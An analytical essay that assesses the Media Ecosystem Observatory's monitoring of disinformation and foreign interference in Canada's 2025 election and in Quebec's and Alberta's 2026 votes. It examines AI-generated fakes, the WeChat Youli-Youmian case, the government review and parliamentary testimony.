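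The evidence supports a warning about the supply of AI fakes. They are cheap to make, the scam pages multiplied faster than Meta removed them, and video generators that could match a voice to the picture came out just after the vote. A catastrophe would also require many people to believe the fakes or stop believing genuine news, and the 2025 evidence for that is much weaker. The Observatory writes that humans still made most of the content in circulation. The claims of election fraud, the other incident it rated moderate, came mainly from influencers and needed little AI. The Observatory also argues that the scam advertisements hardly affected the result because election advertising rarely changes votes, and that argument would apply equally to better-made fakes.

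Loss of trust is the more plausible danger. Someone who recognizes several fake CBC articles as fake may start to doubt real ones. The Observatory mentions this risk, but its evidence on the advertisements includes no comparison of trust in the CBC between people who saw them and people who didn't.

The forecast is also hard to prove wrong because the Observatory sets no date or threshold. It could treat every uneventful election as a further warning. It would be reasonable to abandon the forecast if AI content kept increasing over several elections while trust in real news and people's ability to recognise fakes held steady.

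Some researchers close to the Observatory are at least as worried. Peter Loewen of Cornell University, who co-wrote the 2019 election study, warned members of Parliament about mass-generated AI misinformation, according to the daveberta newsletter post *Fighting misinformation and disinformation needs to be a national priority in Canada*. Tech Newsday's *AI-generated disinformation threatens Canadian democracy, experts warn* reports that Marcus Kolga of DisinfoWatch thinks it is only a matter of time before AI content about Alberta independence and the "51st state" escalates into formal foreign interference. The strongest argument for scepticism comes from the Observatory's own 2025 findings.

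### Alberta and Quebec in 2026

Quebec's election on October 5, 2026, and Alberta's referendum on October 19 gave the Observatory its next chance to track AI content. In April, it had published an investigation of 20 inauthentic YouTube channels that promoted Alberta's secession and its annexation by the United States. The channels had nearly 40 million views, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Slopaganda* (2026), and used paid actors, AI voiceovers and AI avatars to pose as Albertans. CP24 (2026) reported that their thumbnails were often deepfakes of Carney and Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith.

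View counts are weak evidence of the videos' influence in Alberta. The Tyee's *Dishonest Online Campaign Support Alberta Separatism* (2026) reports that the researchers couldn't determine where the videos came from, where their viewers lived or what the makers wanted. Bridgman had told the Calgary Journal (2025) that he thought such videos were made mainly to earn money from clicks, although some state actors were producing similar material. The same article suggests that the makers hired human actors because audiences were getting "tired of all the AI". If so, viewers' dislike of AI limits what it can do alone, but the makers easily got around that by using actors. The Star's *AI 'slopaganda' polluting Canada separatism conversation* (2026) reports that the channels were still publishing a week after the investigation came out.

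*Alberta's Referendum, Online* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use within the independence movement before the referendum. The share of AI images among pro-independence posts on X had grown 3.5-fold since January 2025, though that increase doesn't show how common they were. In some Facebook groups, nearly a third of the images shared were AI images. The team found no covert or coordinated American or Russian campaign.

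These findings support the prediction that AI content would increase, but there is little sign so far that it changed many minds. Pro-independence accounts received about 80% of the engagement on relevant posts, while polls showed roughly two-thirds of Albertans in favour of staying in Canada. This comparison can't rule out that support for independence would have been lower without the online campaign.

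Ross and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries about the consequences of separation, and the answers were unpredictable and conflicting about half the time. Unreliable answers may matter more than fake images for people who consult these tools before voting. In Quebec, 30% of people had used a chatbot for political information and 37% had received it from AI search summaries, according to *L'environnement d'information à l'aube de l'élection québécoise de 2026* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026), a report published as the campaign began. Most respondents had little or no trust in the chatbots' answers, but 57% of those who used chatbots for politics had at least a fair amount of trust in them.

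The Quebec report again lists AI-generated content as an information threat alongside misinformation, attempts to discredit the result in advance, and networks of bots and trolls. In its surveys, 63% of Quebecers were "very" or "extremely" worried about misleading AI content, compared with 53% for disinformation and 44% for foreign governments' influence on Canadian media and politics. The earlier figure of 84% from the federal election also included people who were "moderately" concerned, so the lower Quebec figure doesn't show that worry had fallen.

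The forecast fits better with the Quebec report's observation that comments on AI-generated fake news from foreign-run accounts were often divided between people who took it seriously and people who called it fake. In 2025, about three-quarters of the comments on the scam advertisements called them fake. The two sets of posts are too different to compare directly, but repeating the 2025 count on similar advertisements could show whether people are getting worse at spotting fakes.

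The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Weekly Update 1* (2026) describes AI-generated videos that degraded party leaders early in the Quebec campaign, particularly Christine Fréchette of the governing Coalition Avenir Québec. Several showed her kissing Carney, including one from a would-be independent candidate that had over 130,000 views. Others presented her as a man or as an obedient animal. The team listed the videos as a trend to watch, below the level of an incident, and planned to examine whether they targeted women in particular. The videos weren't mainly meant to deceive. Checking whether viewers believe them would miss most of the harm, since a video can humiliate a candidate even when everyone knows it is fake.

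## How outsiders judged the programme

The Observatory's clearest disagreement with another monitor was about China. On 7 April 2025, three weeks before the vote, the government's Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections (SITE) Task Force announced that it had detected an information operation on the Chinese platform WeChat. SITE's staff come from Canada's intelligence service, cyber security agency, foreign ministry and federal police, and can use classified intelligence. The Observatory used public data to examine the same channel and found "no cause for alarm".

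### Two readings of one channel

The channel, Youli-Youmian, is an anonymous blog and the most popular news account on WeChat. According to the Government of Canada's *Information operation on WeChat targeting the 45th General Election* (2025), intelligence links it to the Chinese Communist Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission. SITE saw spikes in what it believed to be coordinated activity around articles about Carney on 10 and 25 March. The first promoted his firm stance towards the United States, and the second criticised his experience and credentials.

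The articles drew 85,000 to 130,000 interactions, while a post by the state newspaper *People's Daily* averages about 30,000. SITE estimated that the articles had 1 to 3 million views. A group of 30 smaller accounts also reposted the 25 March material over four days, with much lower engagement.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory reviewed everything the channel posted in March and April and asked four questions.

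| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Did the channel focus disproportionately on Canada? | No. Of 93 posts in March, 4 concerned Canada (4.3%), while 58.1% concerned the United States. |
| Did the Canadian posts break with its usual editorial approach? | No clear sign of it. The language seemed factual and didn't clearly favour a party. |
| Did they receive disproportionate engagement? | No. The most popular stood at the 77th percentile, ahead of 71 posts and behind 21. |
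| Was there evidence of impact? | The team saw no sign of material interference through the channel. |

The engagement result is the most persuasive. The most popular of four posts picked at random from the channel would on average be at about the 80th percentile, so the Canadian posts did about as well as chance would predict.

But this comparison would miss any amplification that lifted all the channel's posts. SITE cited a 2023 report that Chinese state-owned companies often assign employees to share Youli-Youmian's posts. If that was routine, the articles about Carney could have been artificially boosted and still looked normal for the channel. SITE's own comparison is no better, because beating *People's Daily* shows only that the channel is popular. The best evidence of coordination is the group of 30 reposting accounts, which the Observatory's analysis leaves out because it covers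 only the channel's own posts.

The two bodies were also addressing slightly different allegations. The Observatory filed the case as "alleged Chinese pro-Liberal influence", but SITE had described "contrasting narratives" about Carney, some favourable and some not. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *PRC-linked WeChat operation targeted Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney* preserves that distinction. So the Observatory's finding that the articles favoured no party doesn't contradict SITE.

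Public text and engagement counts can show what a channel published and whether readers reacted unusually, but not who owns it, who instructs its editors or what those people want. The Observatory accepted SITE's intelligence on ownership and recommended adding the channel to international lists of state-linked entities. But it went beyond its data when it wrote that the channel had probably covered the election as a major world event rather than as part of a targeted campaign. A state-run channel could easily have covered it for both reasons.

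Intelligence on ownership doesn't show the effect on voters. SITE later acknowledged that it couldn't confirm how many of the views came from Canada. Its own background figures suggest the number was small. WeChat has over 1.3 billion users, and a little over 1 million of them are in Canada. If Canadians had read the articles at the same rate as everyone else, about 2,300 of the 3 million views would have come from Canada. They were presumably more interested in Carney than the average user, but even ten times that rate would give only 23,000 views.

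SITE also softened its wording. In April it assessed that the operation was intended to influence Chinese communities in Canada. By October it wrote that the evidence suggested "the potential of foreign interference that could have been aimed" at them. By then the two bodies largely agreed on the operation's effect, but they still differed on coordination and intent, where public data is weakest.

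### The government's review

SITE's October account is an annex to the Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election*, which came out a week before the Observatory's report. The panel of five senior public servants that decides whether to warn the public about election threats concluded that no incident had materially affected the vote. The Observatory reached the same conclusion.

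The review names the Network in three places. The panel met its members before the election, looked at incidents they had raised in public, and wrote that such groups "provide valuable insights into the information environment". But it didn't assess any of the Network's findings or methods. The government also has a stake in the Network's success. Its news release on the review lists the Network's founding grant among the government's own measures to protect democracy (Government of Canada, 2025).

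The annex is more useful as a check on what the Observatory can detect, because it describes three online operations that SITE connected to foreign states:

- **The WeChat articles.** The Observatory covered these, but its account starts from SITE's announcement.
- **A network of websites that recycled Russian state media.** The nearest case on the Observatory's list concerns the Russian broadcaster RT itself, whose attacks on the Liberals Canadian right-wing accounts echoed.
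- **A campaign against Joe Tay**, a Conservative candidate in Toronto and a supporter of democracy in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong police had offered a bounty of HK$1 million for him. Coordinated accounts spread the arrest warrant, and some Chinese platforms suppressed other search results for his name.

The Tay campaign is not among the Observatory's 14 graded incidents, although SITE briefed the panel about it six times, twice as often as it did about WeChat. Part of the campaign was visible without secret intelligence. A staff member running a Chinese-language avatar could have searched for Tay's name and seen that only the bounty and the warrant came up.

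Three cases are too few to estimate how often the Observatory would catch a state operation, but they don't suggest that it would catch most of them. This matters for its central finding that there was no evidence of material covert interference. If the monitoring detects half of serious operations, finding none only halves the odds that one took place. The Observatory warns that classified or police investigations could contradict its findings.

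SITE and the Observatory also classified the cryptocurrency scams differently. SITE judged them "not directly related" to the election or to foreign interference, while the Observatory tagged the scam advertisements as foreign interference and rated them as one of its two most serious incidents. The Observatory itself concluded that the advertisers mainly wanted to steal money, which fits better with SITE's classification, although the scams could still mislead voters.

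### The inquiry and Parliament

The public inquiry into foreign interference published the Canadian Digital Media Research Network's 2024 incident protocol among its documents, but this doesn't mean the inquiry endorsed it.

Bridgman answered questions in person on 27 November 2025 from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs, which was studying foreign election interference. He described the attempts at interference as "small, sporadic, low-engagement and generally ineffective" (*Evidence*, 2025). He also told members that something could very possibly have happened during the election without his team detecting it, such as an unfamiliar kind of campaign by Russia or China or a decision inside a major American platform. He asked them to make platforms disclose more data.

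Members mostly treated Bridgman as an adviser. Élisabeth Brière, a Liberal, accepted the finding about influencers and asked how to regulate them. Christine Normandin of the Bloc Québécois asked how to tell foreign policy from interference, and he answered that the test is whether the activity is secret. Nobody asked how he had chosen the accounts or graded the incidents.

Nobody asked Bridgman about WeChat either. Grant Jackson, a Conservative, said the platform had "promoted Prime Minister Carney and the Liberal team", but put his question to another witness. The other two Conservatives who spoke also questioned other witnesses, so the members with the most reason to challenge the Observatory's interpretation did not do so.

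Another witness, Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, nearly endorsed that reading. He said a network of 42 AI-generated YouTube channels had affected Canadian public perception more than Youli-Youmian had. But he is an associate member of the Network, so this wasn't an outside opinion, and the figure he gave, 220,000 views of a video, doesn't measure a change in perception.

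The hardest questioning concerned SITE and came at a later hearing, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence* (2026) for 10 February. The Conservative Michael Cooper argued that threatening a free and fair election across the whole country is a very high threshold. He repeatedly asked how many ridings foreign actors had targeted besides Tay's, and the officials gave no number.

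His point applies to the Observatory too. Its campaign survey reached an average of about 20 people in each of Canada's 343 ridings, too few to show whether intimidation or false stories changed the result in one Toronto riding. The finding that the election's outcome was not compromised is much better supported for the country as a whole than for any single seat.

### What the press made of it

Much of the coverage reported the findings without testing them. A Canadian Press story of 9 October 2025, carried by the radio station CKOM, opened with the claim that influencers had the "loudest voices" and supported it with the report's percentages and an interview with Bridgman. The story included no comment from outside researchers on the method, though the reporter did seek a response from the culture minister, Steven Guilbeault, who hadn't read the report and defended the Online News Act.

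The story says that influencers needed at least 10,000 followers, but the team's data paper gives a lower minimum for most platforms. An outside expert might have asked about the discrepancy. CJME's observation that the Observatory's earlier brief on influencers left out websites and traditional media was closer to an evaluation.

During the campaign, *Beware of rampant and disguised misinformation on social media platforms* (Lowey, 2025) reported Bridgman's warnings about bots alongside SITE's account of the WeChat operation. Readers would have taken the two as parts of one threat, and the article did not indicate that the Observatory thought the WeChat case minor.

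The government's review drew sharper comment. BNN Bloomberg's *Instances of foreign election interference observed but didn't impact 2025 vote* (2025) relayed the review's reassuring conclusion. In *Reports on foreign interference in Canada's 2025 election raise concerns* (2025), the advocacy group Probe International contrasted the official label "small scale" with the campaigns against Tay and Chinese-Canadian voters. The group was criticising the government, but anyone who accepts its argument should also doubt the Observatory's description of foreign interference attempts as "minor".

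### Money, balance, tone and speed

Neither the hearings nor this coverage is an independent evaluation of the Observatory. They leave some obvious doubts about the programme largely unexplored, though its own publications and Bridgman's testimony address some of these.

The Network depends on federal money. On 16 April, Bridgman told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that the Digital Citizen Initiative, which first funded the Network, was coming to an end, and he urged members to make investment in civic resilience a priority (*Evidence*, 2026). His field stood to gain from public spending on the threat he was giving expert evidence about.

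The WeChat case is some evidence of independence, since the Observatory publicly contradicted a federal security body. A sceptic could answer that the Observatory's conclusion suited the governing party, whose leader had supposedly benefited from the operation. Bridgman's remarks on the Online News Act are harder to explain as favouring that party. He told the committee that the law had brought in $100 million a year from Google for journalism, but that "enormous harm" had followed Meta's removal of news.

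Partisan balance is harder to judge. Six of the 14 graded incidents involved attacks on Carney or the Liberals, while only one, the planted buttons case, centred on an attack on Conservatives. The five influencers whose fraud claims drew the most engagement were all right-wing. This could reflect bias in the choice of cases or what was circulating. SITE's findings partly support the second explanation, because most of the Russian content it observed was also about Carney. The Observatory's heavy reliance on X, where right-wing voices dominate, probably contributed too. The omission of the Tay campaign, which targeted a Conservative, is harder to defend.

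When the Liberal Stéphane Lauzon asked whether parties themselves manipulate information, Bridgman replied that his team's research "doesn't focus on political parties or politicians" and that politicians are victims of manipulation too. That answer understates what the research covers, because the Observatory tracks politicians' posts and breaks down fraud claims by party. Of the fraud claims made by politicians, 95% came from People's Party candidates, 4% from Conservatives and 0.5% from Liberals. Publishing the same breakdown for other kinds of false claim would address questions about balance better than declining to discuss parties.

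The Observatory sounds more alarmed than its results warrant. It concludes in its summary that the election was not compromised, then warns that current trends are "steadily eroding the foundations of democratic trust" and that Canada needs "urgent reform". It justifies the warning by arguing that the danger lies in weak platform rules and poor access to data, which a quiet election does not fix. That is a good argument for reform, but it doesn't show that trust is falling, and nearly four in five Canadians still trusted Elections Canada by election day.

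Alarm itself can also do damage. Bridgman told the committee that the appearance of interference can be more powerful than interference itself, and gave the Kirkland Lake accounts as an example. Brooking made a similar point about governments that disclose minor state operations. But Bridgman had argued during the campaign that secrecy lets false information flourish. The incident levels are a reasonable compromise because they let staff publish a case while calling it minor, but this only works if the summary is as restrained as the levels.

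The Observatory is most open about the trade-off between speed and rigour. It writes that its partners and academic collaborators pressed for rigour and depth, but that speed often took priority. Under the 2024 protocol, later findings may revise earlier ones, and staff are supposed to highlight the corrections. This is a sensible rule for updates published during an investigation, but it doesn't excuse the conflicting counts of potential incidents and of likes on fraud posts in the final report, which the team published more than five months after the vote.
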